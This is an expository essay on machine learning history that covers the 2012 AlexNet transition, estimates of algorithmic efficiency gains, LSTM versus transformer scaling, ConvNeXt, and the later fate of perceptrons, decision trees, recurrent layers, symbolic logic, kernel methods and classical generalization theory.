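When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, many experienced vision researchers were unconvinced, but they changed their minds quickly. One of the six teams in the classification contest used a convolutional network in 2012, 16 of 18 did in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short commentary, notes that a technique rarely takes over in about a year.

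The switch was easy partly because Krizhevsky had published the code. A group at Berkeley also rebuilt AlexNet for the 2013 contest and released its version. But copying the design did not guarantee a good result. Networks from three of the 2013 teams had error rates of 25% to 26%, worse than Singapore's best hand-designed system.

Several defeated teams adapted. Oxford came third in 2012 with Fisher vectors and entered a mixture of old and new methods in 2013. In 2014 it built a very deep convolutional network, came second in classification with an error of 7.3%, and won the contest for locating an object in the picture. The Tokyo laboratory, the 2012 runner-up, still used Fisher vectors in 2013. Its error fell to 24.4%, but most other teams had overtaken it.

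For a year or two, many researchers combined the approaches, most simply by averaging their answers. Singapore's networks had an error of 15.0% on their own and 14.0% with a hand-designed system added. Oxford's network had an error of 17.7% and its improved Fisher vector system 23.1%, but together they had 15.2%. The old features evidently still captured something that these networks missed.

Oxford's improved system was a hybrid. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan and Vedaldi stacked Fisher vector encoders in layers, as in a deep network, but kept SIFT at the bottom. Comparing Oxford's entries shows roughly how much depth contributed. The deeper version closed a little under half the gap between the 27.3% error of the plain Fisher vector system of 2012 and the 17.7% error of Oxford's convolutional network. The rest of the improvement presumably came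 from learning the features, though the entries also differed in other ways.

A more lasting kind of hybrid fed a network's features to a support vector machine. Researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, removed its last layer and ran new pictures through the rest. With a network like AlexNet, this produced 4,096 numbers per picture. A linear support vector machine could learn a new task from those numbers, often with far fewer labelled pictures than the network had needed. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, wrote that such features seemed "poised to quickly replace" hand-designed ones like SIFT.

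In the terms used for speech recognition, this was component substitution, because the network replaced the description and encoding stages while the old classifier stayed. It was also an early form of pretraining with adaptation. The logical next step was to replace the support vector machine with a new final layer and continue training the network on the new task. AlexNet's 15.3% entry had already used a similar approach, since it included networks first trained on all 22,000 ImageNet categories.

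Object detection, which requires a program to find every object in a picture, changed about a year later than classification. In 2013 the University of Amsterdam won the detection contest with SIFT features, using a convolutional network only to estimate which objects were likely to be present. It scored 22.6 out of 100. Another team from the University of Toronto, where AlexNet was developed, built its detector around convolutional networks and scored 11.5. The next year the leading entries all relied on convolutional networks, and the best scored 43.9. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that each increase in training data accounted for only 1 to 4 points of that gain, and attributed most of the rest to better methods.

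In daily practice, the change was close to a replacement. Designing features by hand had been the field's main work, and by 2014 it contributed little to the leading results. But the specialists fared better than their methods. Oxford's researchers went from Fisher vectors to one of the best networks in the world in only two years, and the career study likewise found that staying with familiar work did researchers little harm at first.

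### Why people disagree about 2012

People who call 2012 a revolution usually cite the contest results and the speed of the switch, while people who disagree cite the age of the ideas. Both sides could accept every date and error rate given above.

People could still disagree about how much AlexNet's recent parts mattered. Anyone who thinks it only needed faster chips and more images has to explain why an early version without dropout lost to Fisher vectors, even though it had both. They could answer that researchers would soon have found another way to stop the network memorising its training images, but no one knows how long that would have taken.

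## Whether progress came from a few large changes or many small ones

One way to measure how much a new method matters is to train one model with it and another with an older method until they perform equally well, then compare the compute each needed. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. It puts changes as different as dropout and the transformer on one scale, so we can ask whether a few of them account for most of the progress.

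Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of convolutional networks for image recognition until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computer hardware about 11 times more efficient.

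| Network | Compute saved relative to AlexNet | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44× | 1.8× |

The table seems to support accumulation because no single step dominates, but the series starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold figure may be a serious underestimate, since an older system might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, if it could do so at all.

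The measured gain also depends on the accuracy target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month.

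### Gains that grow with scale

A single number can describe a new method only if the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with

C / f(C)

To see why f(C) might grow, we need the idea of a scaling law. Researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). As developers use more compute, and divide it sensibly between a larger network and more text, the loss falls roughly as

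loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the reducible part shrinks. If α is 0.1, ten times more compute removes about a fifth of the reducible part.

Suppose the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂, with the same E. Setting their losses equal gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute even if nobody improves it further. It may also be worse than the old method in small experiments.

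*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these two cases compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. In its tests on small language models, the compute-independent changes together gave gains of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent changes made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

### An estimate from 231 language models

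Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the total gain from published results instead of retraining old models. They had enough information about 231 models, evaluated on three standard collections of text, to fit a scaling law with separate terms for the number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

They assumed that each year of research had the same effect as increasing N and D by a constant percentage, and fitted those percentages to the results. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the period the whole dataset covers.

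Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Their method also can't show whether progress was smooth, because it assumes a constant rate. When they let the rate change once, the rates before and after differed markedly if the change came at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but not much if it came at other dates. They did not consider this strong evidence of a sudden speed-up, though they had too little data to detect a modest one.

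Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods can compete using less data, the fitted curve understates the contribution of data and overstates that of research. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the error is reversed.

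Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overstated progress, because they estimated the exponent β at about 0.04, while experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37. Their calculation of the rate of progress divides by β, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold if the error affected the whole estimate. But Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponents to the range of model sizes in their data. The correction is too uncertain to adopt, but it shows how little we can infer about the total from published results.

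### Removing one improvement at a time

In a paper revised in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of layers | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
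| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler way of adjusting the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

They then tested whether such gains multiply. If they did, putting four of the older parts back at once would have caused a 3.55-fold loss, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before 2017. It is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of it forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the improvements made after 2017.

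Their explanation is that parts work best with others from the same period. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time makes each new part look more valuable than it was. The size of the effect is uncertain because they estimated the combined gains from fitted curves. Individual training runs give combined gains of 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. These figures are still below the products of the individual gains, so multiplying gains from separate papers is not a reliable way to estimate total progress.

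Gundlach and colleagues also looked at published estimates of the gains from changes they had not tested. The estimates were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, these give a total of about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

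### LSTMs against transformers

The missing gains might appear only at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same kind of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with the older parts and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Most of the increase therefore came from the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the later improvements added little. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain f(C) grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap is about 77-fold according to the fitted curves.

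Speech recognition shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) reports scaling exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, and LSTMs do better at small sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose value depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 instead increases the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain, assuming that developers had followed the Kaplan rule and then switched to the Chinchilla rule.

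They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a compute budget typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, we have to compare their logarithms to find how much each contributed.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
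| Smaller improvements and mixture-of-experts models | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 3.12 out of 3.53, or 88%, so on this reconstruction two changes account for most of the progress. Only one of them was a new kind of network, while the other corrected a mistaken rule about how to allocate compute.

### Why estimates for the transformer differ

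Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Other estimates fall between theirs and the 352-fold figure.

| Source | What the transformer replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A mixture of earlier and rival designs | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) |
| Hernandez and Brown | Google's neural translation system of 2016 | 9× |
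| Hernandez and Brown | The neural translation system of 2014 | 61× |
| Sanderson and colleagues | The best translation systems available in 2017 | 20× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | An LSTM, at 2017 compute | 77× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | An LSTM, at 2023 compute, using Kaplan's rule | 352× |

Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold. The 60-fold figure matches a 61-fold gain over three years of progress in translation, which Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown.

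The different totals explain little of the disagreement about shares. A 352-fold gain would still be 59% of a 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale. The treatment of scale matters more. Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every size, so their estimate barely changes between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. If the advantage grows with scale, some of it would appear in their model as an effect of compute or general progress. They also tried models with exponents that changed over time, which fitted the data almost as well, so it is hard to tell from the published results whether the advantage grows with scale.

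### How far to trust the reconstruction

The total of 3,360 is extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six per weight per token, which is some 65,000 times fewer than the 2023 budget. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the 88% share is more reliable than the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the bias towards large scales as conclusively established, but experiments on such small models can't justify that claim.

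The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer design available in 2012. A two-layer version did worse, but they concede that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. The gap also does not hold for recurrent networks in general, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

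The comparison may have favoured the LSTM because the models were given passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han separated improvements in models between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, from improvements in training text between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive reading of their result, better data explains most of the progress in that period. If so, much of that progress came from gradual work on collecting and filtering text, which fits the accumulation view better than the reconstruction does.

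### A convolutional network rebuilt in 2022

In computer vision, a similar experiment favoured small changes. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats them much like the words of a sentence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that these models matched the performance of ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, with a quarter to half of the compute. Many researchers attributed the difference to attention.

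Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They changed a convolutional network, ResNet-50, step by step to resemble Swin, a vision transformer, without adding attention. Accuracy here is the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess is correct.

| Change, keeping the earlier ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original ResNet-50) | 76.1% |
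| Modern training: 300 passes instead of 90, AdamW and more data augmentation | 78.8% |
| A different division of the layers between stages | 79.4% |
| Cutting the picture into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Filters that each process one channel of the signal | 78.3% |
| Wider layers | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% |
| Moving the one-channel filters to the start of each block | 79.9% |
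| Filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6% |
| GELU, a smoother version of ReLU | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer rescaling steps | 81.4% |
| Layer normalisation, the transformer's rescaling method | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing the picture's resolution | 82.0% |
| Swin transformer of similar size, for comparison | 81.3% |

The finished network, ConvNeXt, was slightly more accurate than the Swin transformer and used about the same compute per image. Better training accounted for nearly half of the 5.8-point improvement, before any change to the network. A larger version improved from 78.2% to 83.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for the matching transformer.

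Liu and colleagues say that none of their design choices was new, since researchers had studied each one separately over the previous decade. This is good evidence for accumulation, but transformers still played a part, because Liu and colleagues took the whole list of changes from them. Vision researchers had not combined these changes until they had a rival design to guide their choice.

The LSTM's rivals pulled ahead of it at larger scales, and small models couldn't show whether transformers would do the same against convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues found no such advantage among models pretrained on 14 million images. Their large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, reached 87.5% accuracy, and the comparable Swin transformer reached 87.3%.

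Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, went much further, pretraining convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled pictures. Their best network reached 90.4% after roughly 110,000 processor-core hours of pretraining on Google's chips. They estimated that comparable vision transformers would need 120,000 hours to reach 90.2% and 280,000 to reach 90.45%. The comparison partly depends on the hardware, because they had optimised NFNets for those chips. On the previous generation of chips, their network would have needed about 250,000 hours, compared with 210,000 for the 90.2% transformer.

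Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that vision transformers outperform convolutional networks in a fair comparison, and took this as support for Sutton's Bitter Lesson. They acknowledged that transformers may have practical advantages, such as using similar components for images and text.

### The effect of compute and the starting point

The main evidence that progress came from a few large changes is that LSTMs and transformers have different scaling exponents. ConvNeXt and the steps after AlexNet are evidence for many small ones. But even for language models alone, the answer depends on the amount of compute.

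In the small experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of about 5.9-fold (7.9 divided by 1.33). Later improvements to transformers, mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokens together gave about 13-fold, if we accept the published estimates. The transformer therefore accounts for about 41% of the logarithmic gain, and the smaller changes together contributed more. Adding the same estimates for data and tokens to the 2023 reconstruction raises the transformer's share to about 60%. These shares are rough, since the value of better data may also depend on scale. Still, most of the gain appears to come from the many smaller changes in small models, and from the transformer in frontier models.

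The starting point for comparison can matter just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2-fold when measured against ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows whether anyone has improved on the transformer recently. Similarly, in vision, Hernandez and Brown would have found a much larger first step if they had been able to start from the systems that AlexNet beat.

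This also means smooth progress is weak evidence for accumulation. If developers spend several times more compute each year, a single invention with a better exponent can produce what looks like a steady stream of improvements. The curve Ho and colleagues fitted is compatible with either many small inventions or one large one whose value kept growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores instead of loss, could not separate these explanations either, because it had too few comparable models at different scales.

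A large gain in efficiency also doesn't require replacing the whole approach. The largest measured gain in language modelling came from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Even if the 352-fold estimate of that gain is right, developers replaced one component, the network design, and still trained neural networks by backpropagation to predict text.

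## What happened to the methods that lost

The transformer replaced the LSTM in language modelling, yet several recent language models contain recurrent layers again. Other methods that lost out have had different fates. Neural networks came back to dominate the field. Some methods stayed in use for particular problems or returned as parts of larger systems, while others now mainly help to explain the methods that replaced them. A few have almost disappeared, along with some of the qualities people valued in them.

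### Neural networks, abandoned twice

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. Its simplest form had one layer of adjustable weights. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and produced a "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong output, a simple rule adjusted the weights. If any setting of the weights could classify all the examples correctly, the rule was certain to find one.

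Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes how Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded his work, presented the perceptron to the press in July 1958. In 97 of 100 trials, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its visual field. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But the perceptron in the demonstration could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size, because it compared images by how much they overlapped, not by their shape.

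Marvin Minsky, a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt's, and Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. They published their results in 1969 in the book *Perceptrons*. The best-known example, which the French history *La revanche des neurones* (2018) also uses, is "exclusive or": the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, that requires

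θ ≥ 0, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The conditions cover the cases where neither input is on, only the first is on, only the second is on, and both are on. The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, the sum is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no setting of the weights satisfies all four.

A second layer solves the problem easily, but nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert had proved nothing general about networks with more layers and offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement". Olazaran shows that many people still took their book as proof that the whole approach was not worth pursuing. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, protested in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine was only "a temporary handhold". By then DARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules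 and logic, and two of the three main neural network groups had moved to other work. Rosenblatt kept building perceptrons until he died in 1971.

Olazaran concludes from this that one side's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and cannot explain the win. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Researchers had been struggling to train networks with several layers since the mid-1960s, before the book came out, and that was a real technical failure. But those who then gave up on such networks for good were relying on a guess. In a 1996 article, Olazaran adds that this official reading of the debate itself resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its acceptance as legitimate, and that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived.

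A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, continued to work on neural networks in the 1970s, mostly away from the main centres of AI. This separation lasted. *Neurons spike back* (2018), the English version of the French history by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, maps which authors are cited together in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. The 100 most cited authors fall into two distinct clusters.

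The first revival came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. According to Olazaran, they developed it by generalising a rule from around 1960 for training single-layer networks. Paul Werbos had found a similar method in the 1970s but met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. After the 1986 result, DARPA funded the field cautiously. A study for the agency led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months.

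Within about ten years, neural networks were out of favour again. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, reported some truth in the joke that Malik recalls about paper titles. The organisers of the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) had pointed out in 2000 that acceptance was less likely for papers with "neural networks" in the title and more likely for those with "support vector machines". Simard and colleagues then reported these error rates on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits:

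| Method | How the training images were varied | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Shifts, rotations and skews | 1.4% |
| Improved support vector machine | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Elastic distortions that imitate an unsteady hand | 0.4% |

The 0.4% was the best result known at the time. The table has no support vector machine trained with elastic distortions, so it doesn't show that networks were better under equal conditions, but they were clearly no worse. Simard and colleagues blamed the networks' low standing on a reputation for needing "arcane black magic" to train. But that low standing was partly deserved. Understanding AI recounts that one of LeCun's systems at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, but that attempts to apply such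 networks to larger and more complex images went badly.

The second revival began shortly before AlexNet. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, a conference report, noted that researchers were using the "once disreputable" word "neural" again.

### Decision trees on tables

Much of the data that companies and hospitals hold is in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact about them. Here the older methods kept their lead for a decade after AlexNet. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "Is the patient over 60?" and makes a prediction at the end. Gradient boosting, the method behind the popular program XGBoost, adds up many small trees:

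new prediction = old prediction + η × (a small tree fitted to the remaining errors)

The number η, usually well below 1, keeps any single tree from having too much influence.

Deep learning researchers tried hard to outperform older methods on tabular data. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) lists some of their designs from 2019 and 2020. SuperTML turned each row of a table into an image so that a convolutional network could process it, DeepGBM trained neural networks to copy what decision trees had learned, and TabTransformer applied the transformer to categorical columns.

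The benchmark study *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared the two approaches after searching extensively for good settings for each. Trees still performed best on medium-sized datasets (about 10,000 rows), even ignoring the networks' longer training time. To find out why, the researchers altered the data and watched how the gap changed. Adding irrelevant columns hurt ordinary networks more than trees. Smoothing out the pattern to be learned hurt the trees, which suggests that they had been picking up irregularities that the networks missed. When the researchers mixed the columns together by rotating the data, the networks outperformed the trees. Each column in a table has its own meaning, and a tree uses one column at a time, whereas a typical network starts by blending them.

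Backpropagation can't adjust a decision tree, so engineers can't easily train one together with the other parts of a deep learning system. That gave them a reason to want a good neural network for tabular data, even if it was only as accurate as trees.

A serious challenge came in January 2025, when Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, in the journal *Nature*. Given a table of known cases and the new rows, TabPFN predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without adjusting its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat earlier methods, including boosted trees. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. A version from November 2025 handles tables of up to about 50,000 rows.

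Trees lost their lead first on small and medium-sized tables, where the 2022 study had found them ahead. Many companies have tables with millions of rows, and the *Nature* results don't show what works best on those. Trees also need little computing power and are easy to install, so they may stay in use even where they are no longer the most accurate choice.

### Recurrence and logic as components

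Recurrent layers returned to language models because attention is expensive for long texts. To write the next token, an attention layer compares it with every earlier one, so the work and the memory needed per token grow with the length of the text. A recurrent layer instead carries forward a summary of fixed size. In the newer recurrent layers, known as state-space or linear recurrent layers, the summary h changes with each token x according to

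hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Aₜ determines how much of the old summary to keep, and Bₜ how much of the new token to add.

An LSTM does much the same, but at each step it also passes its previous output through S-shaped functions, so a chip has to work through the text one token at a time. The simpler formula avoids this. Two steps in a row give

h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

which has the same form as a single step. A chip can therefore combine many steps in parallel during training, as it does with attention. Recurrence came back in a form that suits graphics chips, as Hooker's hardware lottery would lead us to expect.

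A fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long document, so developers usually retain some attention layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, three quarters of the layers are recurrent and the rest use attention. IBM's Granite 4.0, released the next month, includes models with nine state-space layers for each attention layer. Recurrence still carries information forward with little computation in these models, but they also use attention to process the text.

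Formal logic has returned in a more limited role. Early symbolic AI programs searched for proofs by applying logical rules, but the number of possible steps soon grew too large to search. Today a language model can propose a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step follows. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning with Lean checking its proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. By late 2026, AI developers were publishing proofs of famous open problems along with Lean-checked versions.

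This arrangement uses the network for searching, which symbolic AI did badly, and logic for checking, which it has always done well. Logic has survived partly because it is exact, and exactness seems to have helped search survive in chess and Go too. Lean can confirm only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, so somebody still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

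Some researchers want symbolic methods to have a larger role. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports on Unreasonable Labs, a start-up whose co-founder Yuan Cao thinks that language models can only recombine what they know and need a symbolic system to invent new concepts. In one demonstration, the company's software suggested a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. The article's writer and editor gave the same task to an ordinary language model and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Their test was informal and they aren't engineers, but there is little evidence so far that the symbolic part made the difference.

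### Kernel methods as an explanation of neural networks

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. Kernel methods, which include most support vector machines used in practice, make predictions by using a kernel to compare a new example with the training examples. They lost to neural networks in vision, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that a sufficiently wide neural network behaves like a kernel method.

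Suppose a network f learns by many tiny adjustments to its weights, each of which reduces the squared error on the training examples. Its output for any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −average over training examples i of K(x, xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i. The kernel K, called the neural tangent kernel, is

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w)

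K is large when adjusting the weights for one input would also shift the output for the other. If the network's output for xᵢ is too high, training lowers it, along with the outputs for similar inputs.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, K settles on a fixed formula and stays constant throughout training, so the network learns exactly as a kernel method would. The error is a complicated function of the weights, with many dips where training might get stuck, but it is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the network's outputs. If the fixed kernel meets a technical condition, training is certain to reach the bottom of the bowl, which restores a guarantee that neural networks normally lack. Jacot and colleagues proved that the condition holds for networks with at least two layers and inputs scaled to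 the same length, unless the activation function is a polynomial.

The theorem is exact only in a limit where K never changes, so the network's measure of similarity after training is the same as it was with random weights. But deep networks succeeded largely because they learn which similarities matter, for instance that two photographs of the same breed of dog belong together. Networks in that limit do little of this learning. The theory is a useful approximation for some wide networks, but it doesn't explain why AlexNet beat the support vector machines.

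### Why double descent looked like a refutation

Statistical machine learning also left behind a theory of when a model will work on new data. In this classical account, a model that is too simple misses the pattern, and one that is too complex fits the noise in the training examples. As models grow, their error on new data should therefore fall and then rise, in a U-shaped curve. According to a standard textbook, a model with no training error would typically do badly on new data.

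Deep networks often have no training error and still do well on new data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises, as expected, peaking around the point where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. If the model keeps growing, the error falls again. The U-shaped curve seemed to describe only the first part of this pattern, and many people concluded that deep learning needed a new theory.

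*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that deep learning did not overturn the classical theory of generalization. Even in linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of features, error on new data can rise and then fall again as features are added. With n noisy training examples and exactly n features, usually only one set of weights fits all the examples. It fits the noise too, often with huge positive and negative weights that nearly cancel out. With many more features, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. The standard procedure chooses the one with the smallest weights, and this solution tends to become smoother as features are added, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity.

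Wilson also traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that Belkin's own paper demonstrated it with random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A related puzzle is that neural networks can memorise randomly labelled pictures but still learn real patterns when the labels are right. Wilson reproduces this with a polynomial of degree 150, using a penalty that is larger for higher powers. The polynomial follows a simple curve when one fits the data, but it can also fit pure noise.

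The theory that Wilson thinks can accommodate all this is also old. In simplified form, for a model h trained on n examples,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P(h) is a weight assigned to the model h before seeing the data, with more weight on simpler models, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound depends on how simple the model found by training is, regardless of how many other models the network could have represented. If h can be compressed into C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly C × ln 2, so a large network with a short description gets a good guarantee.

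With 50,000 training images, the model must be compressed to about 1,400 bits or fewer for the formula to add less than 10 percentage points to the training error. Researchers have refined the approach, known as PAC-Bayes, so that it needs fewer bits. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of weights, tested on CIFAR-10. Guessing among that test's ten categories of picture would give an error of 90%.

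Wilson makes a good case that deep learning did not refute statistics, but some of the older theory fared badly. VC dimension, which measures how many examples a family of models could fit under any labelling, gives no useful guarantee for a network that can memorise random labels. It had been one of the main theoretical arguments for support vector machines. PAC-Bayes also explains success mostly after the fact, because researchers have to train a network to find out how far it can be compressed. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks end up more compressible. In 2010, then, established theory could have allowed for the success of large networks, but it gave researchers little reason to expect it.

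### What was lost

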